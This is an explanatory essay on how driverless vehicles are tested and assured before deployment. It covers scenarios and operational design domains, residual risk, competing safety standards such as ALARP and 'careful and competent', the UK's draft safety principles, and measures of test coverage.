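# Testing autonomous systems before deployment, and the evidence owed to the people they affect

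## What does it mean to test a system for all its likely uses?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Driverless cars are the best-known example, but delivery robots, underwater vehicles, some military drones and software agents (programs that operate other programs on a user's behalf) are also autonomous systems. Ordinary automation, such as a lift, repeats what its engineers programmed, whereas an autonomous system also has to cope with situations that nobody anticipated or programmed it to handle. According to Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, this ability makes these systems both valuable and hard to trust.

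Engineers call the remedy assurance, which means justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably in use, but not a guarantee that it will. Dstl also wants the evidence to include failures, which testers find by trying to make the system misbehave, and if they find none, they probably have not looked hard enough.

Suppose a company that runs driverless taxis in one city wants to open in another, which has more rain, narrower streets and trams. Before it opens there, it needs to work out what it can show about how its cars will behave in the new city, and whom it must show.

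### Verification, validation and the operational design domain

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification fits the real use. Suppose the specification requires the taxi, travelling at 40 km/h on a dry road, to stop for any pedestrian who comes into view 20 metres ahead. Engineers can verify that on a test track in an afternoon. But if buses in the new city stop so close to the traffic lane that pedestrians come into view at 12 metres, the taxi can pass those tests and still fail to stop in time there.

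Verification needs a precise specification, which autonomous systems often lack. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires them to "maintain appropriate distances from other road users". Someone has to define "appropriate" in metres before a vehicle can be tested against this requirement. Machine learning makes specification harder still, because the training examples act as part of it. Dstl warns that an algorithm will not display a behaviour that is missing from its training data. The taxi company's validation therefore includes checking how closely the streets in its data resemble the streets it is moving to.

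A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, that its maker designed it for. Under the EU regulation, the car must itself recognise several of these conditions, including rain, fog, time of day, road markings and road type. When it reaches the edge of its ODD, it must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means slowing to a stop in the safest place it can find.

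A company can make testing a self-driving taxi easier by shrinking its operational design domain (ODD), for example by excluding heavy rain or streets with trams. But the taxi will then refuse more journeys, and will have to pull over if heavy rain starts during a trip. Moving to a new city usually means widening the ODD, and evidence from the old city applies only as far as the conditions match.

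### One situation at three levels

The unit of testing is a scenario, a description of how a situation unfolds over time. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) noticed that engineers' requirements for scenarios conflicted, because experts looking for hazards need plain language they can discuss and extend, while a simulator needs exact numbers. They proposed writing each scenario at three levels of detail, which engineers still use today.

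The functional scenario is a description in words: a taxi passes a bus at a stop, and a pedestrian steps out from behind the bus into the taxi's path.

The logical scenario replaces the words with quantities and gives each quantity a range. Engineers can also assign probabilities to the values in a range and specify how one quantity relates to another. In this example, the closer the taxi passes to the bus, the later the pedestrian comes into view.

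The concrete scenario fixes one value for every quantity. Only at this level can anyone run a test. The figures below are illustrative.

| Quantity | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario A | Concrete scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi's speed | 20–50 km/h | 40 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Distance ahead at which the pedestrian comes into view | 5–40 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| Gap between bus and taxi | 0.5–2 m | 1 m | 1 m |
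| Pedestrian's walking speed | 0.5–3 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Braking that the road surface allows | 3–8 m/s² | 7 m/s² (dry) | 4 m/s² (wet) |

If the taxi takes half a second to react, it covers 5.6 metres in that time at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration. In scenario A the braking distance is 8.8 metres, so the taxi stops after 14.4 metres, short of the pedestrian's line. In scenario B the braking distance is 15.4 metres and the total is 21, so the taxi is still moving at about 10 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian's line, about 2.6 seconds after the pedestrian appeared. By then the pedestrian has walked 2.6 metres out from the bus and is still in front of the taxi, which is 1.9 metres wide.

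If the walking speed in scenario B is raised to 1.5 metres per second, the pedestrian just clears the car and nobody is hurt. The danger comes from a combination of values, so checking each quantity separately would miss it.

The single sentence about a bus yields 100,000 concrete scenarios if each of its five quantities can take ten values. With continuous ranges the number has no limit, as Menzel and colleagues point out, so testers have to choose representative values. It is also hard to determine how much of the range those values cover.

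A concrete scenario becomes a test case only when it has a criterion for passing or failing. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes this distinction from a draft of ISO 21448, an international standard. In the bus example, "no contact" seems an obvious criterion, but the physics doesn't determine whether a taxi should pass if it misses the pedestrian by ten centimetres, or if it brakes so hard that the car behind runs into it.

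### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

In scenario B, the taxi hits someone even though its sensors, brakes and other parts all work as their makers intended. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of hazard, in which a system has no fault but is not good enough for the situation. An older car-industry standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by faults.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, describe how the standard sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. This gives four areas:

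- Known and safe. Scenario A belongs here once the engineers have run it and the taxi has stopped.
- Known and unsafe. Scenario B belongs here as soon as a test has exposed it.
- Unknown and unsafe. Nobody has thought of the situation and the taxi would handle it badly. Perhaps the bus carries a life-size photograph of a crowd along its side, and the software takes the real pedestrian for part of the picture.
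- Unknown and safe. Nobody has thought of the situation, but the taxi would cope. Such cases hurt no one, though the company cannot offer them as evidence either.

Testing works well on the known unsafe area because engineers have a specific scenario to fix. They can improve the software, rule out driving in heavy rain, or make the taxi slow to 30 km/h beside a stopped bus. Then they run scenario B again with every other value unchanged. At 30 km/h on the wet road, the taxi stops after about 13 metres, and the scenario moves into the known safe area.

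Engineers cannot rerun cases from the unknown unsafe area until they find them. They can search by driving on open roads, by varying simulations at random or, as Hodge and colleagues do, by having one language model generate difficult scenarios while another criticises them. Once they find a case, it becomes known and unsafe, and they can fix how the system handles it. They can count the cases they have found, but they don't know how many remain. If a month of searching finds nothing, there may be few cases left, or the engineers may be searching in the wrong place.

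Simon Burton, then in charge of vehicle systems safety at the supplier Bosch, reached much the same view in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). He wrote that simulation and similar methods can show that a car copes with conditions already known to cause trouble, but are less suited to arguing that it will cope with unknown ones, so some testing with real vehicles will always be necessary. He also cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that none remain. Burton added that testing must start again after every change to the driving function or its environment, which would include a move to a new city.

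Residual risk is the risk that remains after all testing and safety measures. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers can reduce it but never remove it, because they cannot foresee every situation a car will meet over its lifetime. ISO 21448 still requires developers to set criteria for acceptable residual risk and produce evidence that the risk from unknown scenarios meets them, according to the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). After release, developers must monitor the cars in the field, partly to check their forecast of residual risk against journeys with real passengers.

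### Who decides what is likely?

Regulators ask companies to cover reasonably foreseeable situations. No company can test for all possible uses, because nobody can list them. Under the EU regulation, a car must handle all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in. The French transport ministry's guidance, DGITM (2025), aims to cover the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations and includes about ten essential scenarios that every applicant must test.

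Rare events can be foreseeable. A pedestrian is unlikely to step out from behind a bus on any one journey, yet driving instructors warn of it, and the EU regulation specifically mentions obstructed pedestrians. Predictable human error counts as well, since the European Commission includes reasonably foreseeable misuse by passengers and other road users.

The size of the fleet matters too. An event that occurs once in a million trips is unlikely to affect any one passenger, but a fleet of five hundred taxis, each making twenty trips a day, will encounter it about every hundred days. A company could fairly leave such an event aside in a trial with five cars, but it may be nearly certain to occur in the first year of full service.

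In practice, the manufacturer makes most of these decisions. Under the EU regulation, it sets the boundaries of the ODD and defines the criteria for judging residual risk, taking account of accident data and the performance of careful human drivers where such figures exist. For automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) divides the decisions more evenly. The manufacturer selects the relevant scenarios from a set list, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand further scenarios.

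It makes sense for the manufacturer to propose the first list of test scenarios because it knows the system best, but it also gains the most from a short list. The authority's power to add scenarios is an effective check only if its staff can think of what the manufacturer left out.

### Who can the taxi harm?

The affected people are everyone a system can harm, including those who never chose to use it, such as the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers near an autonomous vehicle. The EU regulation forbids designers to rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below the lives of those inside.

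The taxi has to interact safely with police officers, road maintenance workers and emergency crews, who encounter it while working and may direct traffic by hand or close a street without warning. Failures in these interactions can cause harm that crash statistics don't include. For example, a taxi that blocks the exit of a fire station injures nobody directly, but someone across town waits longer for help. Nolte and colleagues note that broader definitions of harm include flawed interactions with emergency responders.

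The workers who test the system also belong on the list. A safety driver, who sits at the wheel during trials and takes over when the software fails, faces the car's risks before most of the evidence about its safety exists.

Children and animals cannot be expected to know the rules of the road. A proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, written for the UN rules on automated driving, would count them as road users and require manufacturers to allow for their less predictable behaviour.

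Manufacturers increasingly have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the UN's draft technical regulation relies on a safety case instead of a single pass mark. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also keep monitoring performance once the vehicles are on the road.

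In the EU, the taxi company's evidence goes first to the authority that approves the vehicle. Approval alone does not let the company operate in the new city, because member states can still regulate how such vehicles circulate and how local transport services run them. The operating manual, which includes restrictions on weather and speed, goes to the owner, the operators and the relevant national authorities, but not to the pedestrian behind the bus.

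## How safe does an autonomous system have to be?

An approval authority that receives the taxi company's evidence needs a rule for deciding whether the residual risk is low enough. Lawyers, car engineers and railway companies have written several such rules. The same taxi can pass one and fail another, and each rule requires different measurements.

| Standard | What it demands | What someone would have to measure |
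|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Fewer crashes per mile than human drivers as a whole | Crash rates of the fleet and of all human drivers on comparable roads |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | Driving at least as good as that of a sober, attentive, law-abiding person | Behaviour in tests, or the crash rate of such drivers alone |
| Positive risk balance | Less harm in total with the system than without it | Deaths and injuries across all traffic, and an estimate of what they would otherwise have been |
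| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining risk that society would find unacceptable | Likelihood and severity of each hazard |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Every further safety measure, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit | Cost and benefit of each available measure |
| GAMAB (French railways) | A new system at least as safe overall as the comparable existing one | Total risk of both systems |
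| MEM (German railways) | Only a small addition to the lowest death rate of any age group | Each exposed person's yearly chance of being killed by the system |

### Comparisons with human drivers

The average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose impaired drivers cover 5 per cent of all miles and crash ten times per million miles, while everyone else crashes once. The average is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45 crashes per million miles. A taxi that is 10 per cent better than average crashes about 1.3 times per million miles, which is 30 per cent more often than a sober, attentive driver. Taking that taxi is much safer than riding with a drunk driver but riskier than riding with a careful friend.

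Comparing the taxi with careful and competent drivers avoids this problem, but their crash rate is hard to work out. Police forces count crashes, but they don't know how many miles careful people drive without one. An authority can estimate the rate from selected data, or it can judge how the taxi drives, as an examiner does in a driving test.

Positive risk balance became prominent in 2017, when a German government ethics commission made it a condition for approving automated vehicles. The balance covers more than a driverless taxi's own crashes. If cheap driverless taxis draw passengers away from trains, road deaths can rise even though each taxi is safer than the average car. A taxi company cannot rule this out from its own crash records, because doing so requires an estimate of how people would have travelled without the taxis.

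### Rules from industry

"Absence of unreasonable risk" comes from the car industry's safety standards. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and argue that society would accept the remaining risk. The UN regulation on automated driving has the same aim. It also requires systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation document.

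The requirement to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from British workplace safety law and doesn't depend on how well humans drive. Suppose an extra sensor costs £2,000 per taxi, or £1 million for a fleet of five hundred, and engineers expect it to prevent one death over the fleet's life. The company would have to fit it, even if its taxis already crashed far less often than human drivers. If the sensor cost £1 million per taxi, or £500 million for the fleet, the company could reasonably refuse. To check whether the company has met the requirement, the authority has to see the measures the company rejected as well as those it adopted.

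GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "at least as good overall". Because the comparison is overall, a new railway can be worse than the old one in some respects if it makes up for this in others. When engineers apply the rule to taxis, the result depends on which existing system they choose for comparison. If they choose human-driven taxis, GAMAB comes close to the average-driver test, but if they choose the best driverless fleet already in service, the required level of safety rises every time a competitor improves.

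Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) sets an absolute limit on the risk a system may add. It starts from the death rate of children between 5 and 15, the lowest of any age group in developed countries, which railway engineers put at 2 in 10,000 a year. Because people are exposed to many technical systems at once, each may add only about a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Human driving would fail this test. RoSPA's *Automated vehicles* (2025), a consultation response from a British accident-prevention charity, gives 1,624 road deaths in Great Britain in 2023, which is about 1 for every 41,000 inhabitants. Deaths would have to fall by about 60 per cent to meet the limit, and the risk to people who spend more time than average on the roads would still exceed it.

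### The British standard

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered three standards during their review of self-driving vehicles:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The second standard would require investigators to assign blame for every crash, and a car could meet it while failing to avoid crashes that other people caused. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. In January 2022 the Commissions therefore recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a standard. The government at the time proposed "competent and careful", which 56 per cent of respondents to its consultation supported and 39 per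 cent opposed.

Parliament then put two aims into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain must be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim is a positive risk balance, though the Act does not use that term.

In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft Statement of Safety Principles, which the Secretary of State will use when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The draft sets the standard as safety "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. Its ten principles describe how a vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably. It should also improve safety for everyone, interact safely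 with other road users and emergency services, keep within its design limits, and suit the territory where it operates.

The draft sets no numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department argues that early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results, that crash rates vary between types of road, and that some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures also arrive too late to help the minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle. Examiners can watch how a vehicle drives before anyone has been hurt, and Britain's driving and vehicle agencies have already adapted the human driving test for this purpose. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

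All this rests on the Department's stated assumption that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. A short test works for humans because the examiner can take a great deal for granted, such as that someone who handles a roundabout well will also recognise a child in fancy dress. This inference is weaker for software, which can drive flawlessly for an hour and then misread something that no person would, and every car in the fleet may make the same mistake.

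Even the word "equivalent" has more than one meaning. In the bus example, the taxi travelling at 40 km/h on a dry road reacts in half a second and stops short of the pedestrian 20 metres ahead. One contributor to an earlier government call for evidence said that courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable reaction time for a human. At that speed, a person who took 1.6 seconds to react would need 26.6 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian. But a careful person might have expected someone to step out and slowed to 32 km/h, which is just slow enough to stop in time. A regulator could ask the taxi to match the human's reactions, the human's caution, or the better of the two in each situation, though only the last would make full use of what the machine can do.

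### Too low or too vague?

The call for evidence ran from June to September 2025 and drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations but none from a disability group. In the Department's summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), several critics said the standard was too low. They thought it implied that the government accepted the current number of road deaths, and they found it unambitious to hold a machine that never gets tired to a human standard. RoSPA wanted careful driving to be "a floor, not a ceiling". CIHT (2026), the professional body for highways and transportation, also argued in its response to the 2026 draft that the vehicles should do more than match careful drivers.

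The Department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard. When it asked what better-than-careful driving would look like, many respondents described behaviours that others had listed as ordinary careful driving. It also expects that requirements beyond the UN regulation would delay vehicles that might save lives. The industry group techUK agrees, and in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* calls the standard "genuinely demanding" and materially higher than that of the average driver.

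The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, because supporters of the draft share it. ITS UK, an association for the transport technology industry, backs the principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. techUK also wants further guidance. Some contributors to the call for evidence pointed out that case law sets no absolute standard for careless driving, and therefore none for careful driving. Others thought the UN's "absence of unreasonable risk" was too vague to apply and possibly at odds with the British Act, which refers to vehicles being "acceptably safe".

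Vague wording matters most to the people with the least protection. Clinch and Chamberlayne, two lawyers at the firm Stewarts, object in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the draft asks vehicles to "be considerate around" pedestrians and disabled people, which sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard. They also want vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, whereas the draft only asks them to "seek to" minimise it.

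The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. The next steps, techUK says, are for the Department to analyse the responses and for Parliament to approve a final version before it takes effect. A separate consultation on the wider regulatory framework has been delayed. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still described it as imminent on 24 September, but techUK expects it around the turn of the year.

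### What the public made of the standard

Before drafting the principles, the government commissioned workshops to find out how people understood "careful and competent". The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes two workshops, one for drivers and one for non-drivers, in each of three places: Leicester, the smaller city of Stirling, and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. The 84 participants watched a video, questioned experts, looked at casualty figures, and sorted cards showing road situations and types of evidence. They filled in surveys before and after.

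The share of people surveyed who thought the "careful and competent" standard was a reasonable way to judge automated vehicles rose from 38 per cent beforehand to 73 per cent afterwards, while the share who were unsure fell from 45 to 17 per cent. Participants rejected the average driver as too low a benchmark, and accepted "careful and competent" only once it was clear that it meant something higher. They disagreed about how much higher. Some people in Stirling equated it with the top 5 per cent of drivers, while one participant thought that half of all drivers already met it.

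The researchers warn that the sample doesn't represent the country. They also struggled to recruit rural non-drivers, and only 11 took part. The rise in support should be interpreted with particular caution, because the organisers had shown participants a chart placing careful and competent driving well above the average. The researchers suggest that the chart may have won more support than the phrase alone would have. The second survey therefore shows what people think of the standard after hearing a favourable explanation, which most of the public will never hear.

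When asked which type of information they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world crash and injury data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Participants distrusted information directly from manufacturers. The Department cites the workshops to support its reliance on behaviour, since participants naturally described good driving in terms of behaviour. But the researchers concluded that regulators may need to measure both behaviour and outcomes, and recommended concrete, measurable criteria. The draft leaves outcomes to the two general aims in the Act and to annual monitoring after deployment.

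### The case against waiting

The Department's worry about delay has a well-known precedent in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND. They asked how many people would die while a country waited for nearly perfect cars. Their model, summarised in RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, covered 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how fast they improve and how quickly people adopt them. In each scenario, they compared allowing cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

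Introducing autonomous vehicles early did better than waiting in nearly all scenarios over the short term and in all of them over the long term. It prevented thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

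A rough calculation shows where such large numbers come from. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in a single year. If driverless cars covered a tenth of all miles and were 10 per cent safer, they would prevent about 350 deaths. If they covered half of all miles and were 90 per cent safer, they would prevent about 15,800. So most of the benefit comes from later, much better cars, and the argument depends on early deployment bringing those cars sooner. Kalra and Groves assume it does, because developers can use the experience that cars gather on the road to improve them.

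That assumption may be wrong, because developers can also learn from simulation and from trials with safety drivers. If they could learn nearly as much this way, waiting would lead to far fewer deaths than the model predicts. A regulator would also have to establish that a car is 10 per cent safer, and with little data it might approve one that is 10 per cent worse. One contributor to the British call for evidence warned that early deployment could increase collisions.

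Another objection is that a few shocking crashes could turn people against the technology and delay the better cars that produce most of the benefit. Survey experiments suggest that people judge machines more strictly. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either self-driving or human-driven vehicles. The self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be equally tolerable. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced part of this demand to people's belief that they drive better than average, which makes a car that is safer than the average driver seem less safe than their own driving.

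Survey answers may not predict what people do once they can hail a cheap driverless taxi. In an earlier British survey by the consultancy DG Cities, cited by the Department for Transport, many respondents did not treat safety as a priority, although a standard above careful and competent driving could still have raised support significantly. Strict public demands also do not refute Kalra and Groves, who could reply that people die while the public decides. But their model totals deaths across the whole population, so it cannot show whether those who face a new risk are also those who benefit.

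### When the total falls and pedestrians die

Suppose driverless cars replace all human-driven cars in a city. This ends speeding and drunk driving, which saves the lives of many people inside vehicles, but the new cars are slow to detect pedestrians on unlit streets.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 32 |
| Cyclists and motorcyclists | 15 | 13 |
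| Total | 100 | 75 |

Total deaths fall by a quarter, so the cars are safer than the average driver, achieve a positive risk balance and satisfy GAMAB, even though pedestrian deaths rise by 28 per cent. Under ALARP, the company would at least have to ask whether it could afford better night sensors.

The British draft addresses this case in its sixth principle, under which vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The principle grew out of a proposal on equality and fairness. In the call for evidence, 85 per cent of those who answered the question supported that proposal. The principle doesn't define "disproportionate", so a pedestrians' group could say that seven extra deaths are plainly disproportionate, and the company could answer that its cars save thirty people inside vehicles for every seven extra pedestrians they kill.

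The authority might also take years to notice the rise in pedestrian deaths. Yearly death counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the count. The total fell by 25, nearly twice the difference of 13 or so that chance would typically produce. Pedestrian deaths rose by only 7, which is about what chance alone would typically produce. The authority would need roughly four years of figures from before the change and four from after it to be as confident about that rise as it was about the fall in the total after one year.

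Evidence about smaller groups takes even longer to gather. Contributors to the Department for Transport's call for evidence feared that sensors might miss wheelchair users, people with guide dogs, or children because of their height, and several asked for incident data separated by type of road user. Even those figures could mislead if frightened people stopped walking, because pedestrian deaths would then fall even if the vehicles were no safer. RoSPA wants regulators to count that avoidance as a harm, which means measuring how much people walk and cycle as well as how many are hurt.

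## How can the situations be listed, and how do we know what is missing?

Until the taxi company has carried passengers in the new city, it has no crash figures from there to compare with human drivers', so it has to rely on tests. The approval authority will want to know how the company chose those tests and what it left out.

### From driving conditions to test cases

The company first describes the taxi's operational design domain (ODD). Engineers often sort its conditions into six layers used by the German research project PEGASUS: the shape of the road, signs and traffic rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. For each layer, the company lists the parameters that matter and gives each a range, such as rainfall from 0 to 10 millimetres an hour.

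The operational design domain (ODD) also has to record how the parameters depend on one another, since rain lengthens braking distances and may also reduce the number of cyclists. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that experts can often state the range of a single parameter but find many of the dependencies almost impossible to define in advance. The paper's method instead derives the ODD from recorded data. It treats each recorded combination of conditions as a point, and counts a new combination as inside the ODD if it lies close enough to the recorded ones. This captures dependencies nobody thought to write down, but leaves out conditions that never occurred during the recording. If the company then checked its tests against the same recordings, it would find few gaps even if the recordings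 had missed many conditions.

An ODD defines where the taxi may drive but not what it must be able to do there. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, add a list of 21 behaviours, such as changing lanes, obeying traffic signals and turning across oncoming traffic. Combining a behaviour with different conditions produces a family of scenarios, such as turning across oncoming traffic in rain, at night or where a tram hides the far lane. The three engineers, who work for Torc Robotics, offer the list as an illustration and say it is not complete.

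Other scenarios come from expert analysis, crash records and recorded driving. Experts read the traffic rules and look for weak points in the taxi's design, but they can only list what they think of. Crash records show where people have been hurt, but human mistakes caused most of those crashes, and the taxi may make different ones. Recorded driving shows everyday situations and how often they occur, but it contains few dangerous moments.

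The company then gives each parameter in a scenario a range and, where it has the data, a frequency. For the pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus, recordings might show that most people walk at 1 to 1.5 metres per second and that one in fifty runs. The company needs the frequencies to work out how much a failure matters, although they don't affect whether the taxi passes a particular test.

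Finally, the company selects concrete tests. Replaying a recorded drive may test one version of a car's software but not another, as Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) illustrate in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* In their example, one version changes lanes into a gap and comes too close to another vehicle, which exposes a fault. A more cautious version stays in its lane, so the same recording no longer tests lane changing. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt later showed that replaying recordings is generally equivalent to testing at random, and that each new system needs its own test cases. Testers therefore choose values at the extremes of each range, where failures are more likely, or use simulators to search for dangerous values. They can also spread their tests systematically over the possible combinations.

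### A million combinations at one bus stop

Suppose ten factors affect how the taxi drives past a bus stop, and the company gives each factor four values. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute per simulation, a single computer would need two years to run them all, and an eleventh factor would raise that to eight years. Amersbach and Winner, in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, conclude that testers can neither drive the distance that statistics would require nor run every combination. They therefore need a rule for how much testing is enough, and everyone involved has to accept it.

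One such rule comes from software testing, where many faults appear as soon as two particular settings coincide. A pairwise covering array is a set of tests in which every value of each factor meets every value of every other factor at least once. With three factors of two values each, there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Road | Light | Cyclist nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
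| 1 | Dry | Day | No |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Yes |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Yes |
| 4 | Wet | Night | No |

The taxi meets a cyclist at night in test 2 and a cyclist on a wet road in test 3, and it drives on a wet road at night in test 4. But it never meets a cyclist on a wet road at night, which may be the most dangerous case.

Higher-order arrays cover every combination of three factors, or four, and need more tests. For the ten factors at the bus stop, the numbers are:

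| What the tests must include | Combinations of values | Fewest tests that could include them |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of two factors | 720 | 16 |
| Every combination of three factors | 7,680 | 64 |
| Every combination of four factors | 53,760 | 256 |
| Every combination of all ten | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

In practice the combinations don't fit together perfectly, so a pairwise array for ten factors takes about thirty tests, far fewer than the million or so needed to test every combination. But thirty tests can include at most 3,600 of the 7,680 three-factor combinations, less than half, and at most 12 per cent of the four-factor ones.

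In the earlier bus example, the taxi hit the pedestrian because four values combined: a speed of 40 km/h, a wet road, a pedestrian who came into view 20 metres ahead, and a walking speed of 1 metre per second. A pairwise array could easily miss that combination. Yet engineers usually argue for coverage one factor at a time, or for two or three factors together at most, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026).

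Even a four-factor array tests only the values the company picked. If the taxi passes at 30 and 40 km/h but fails at 35, because its software switches between two ways of braking at that speed, an array that includes only multiples of 10 will not expose the fault. An array also doesn't test the order of events unless order is one of its factors.

### What a coverage percentage counts

Coverage is the share of situations in a defined set that testing has exercised. Kilometres driven do not measure coverage because there is no total to divide them by, and the number of failures found does not measure it because the total number of failures is unknown. Several other measures do have a known total, and the same tests can score very differently on them.

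ODD coverage is the share of the stated driving conditions that the tests or recordings include. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) describes a version in which testers sort scenarios into categories, tag them by condition, and decide how many examples they want of each pairing of category and tag. Extra examples of one pairing don't make up for missing examples of another. If testers want n examples of each pairing and find N of a given one, coverage is the sum of min(n, N) over all pairings, divided by n times the number of pairings.

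Suppose the taxi company has two categories, passing a stopped bus and crossing a tram line, and two tags, rain and darkness. It has recorded 40 bus passes in rain and 25 in darkness, and 10 tram crossings in rain and 4 in darkness. If it wants ten examples of each combination, coverage is (10 + 10 + 10 + 4) / 40, or 85 per cent. If it wants only one of each, coverage is 100 per cent, and if it wants a hundred, coverage falls to about 20 per cent. The percentage means little unless the company also states how many examples it wanted.

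Parameter-space coverage is the share of a scenario's possible combinations of values that testers have run. With five quantities and ten values for each, the bus scenario has 100,000 combinations, so 2,000 different tests cover 2 per cent. If the company allows only five values for each quantity, there are 3,125 combinations, and 2,000 tests can cover 64 per cent. Coverage rises even though the company has done the same amount of testing and learned no more about the taxi.

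Situation coverage is the share of the listed kinds of situation that the taxi has faced in testing. It treats a common, harmless kind and a rare, deadly one as equal, so testers may weight each kind by exposure, meaning how often it occurs, or by the harm they expect from it. These figures are invented:

| Kind of situation | Share of all situations | Share of expected harm | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
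| Following another car | 80% | 15% | Yes |
| Passing a stopped bus | 15% | 30% | Yes |
| Crossing a tram line | 4.5% | 35% | No |
| Meeting a fire engine on a call | 0.5% | 20% | No |

The company has tested two of the four kinds of situation, so its situation coverage is 50 per cent. Coverage is 95 per cent when weighted by exposure and 45 per cent when weighted by harm. A company could make its testing look more thorough by reporting only the exposure-weighted figure.

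Weighting by harm comes closest to what the people on the street care about, but it is the hardest method. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, calculate a scenario's risk by multiplying its exposure, the probability of a crash and the consequences of that crash, and then add up the risks over the whole ODD. The company doesn't yet know the probability of a crash in an untested situation, so it has to start with estimates and correct them as the results come in.

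### Sorting ninety thousand scenes

To measure any of this on real driving, someone has to decide which kind of situation each recording contains. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this takes a person 10 to 15 minutes per scene. At that rate, one person working full-time would need about ten years to classify its 90,000 scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long.

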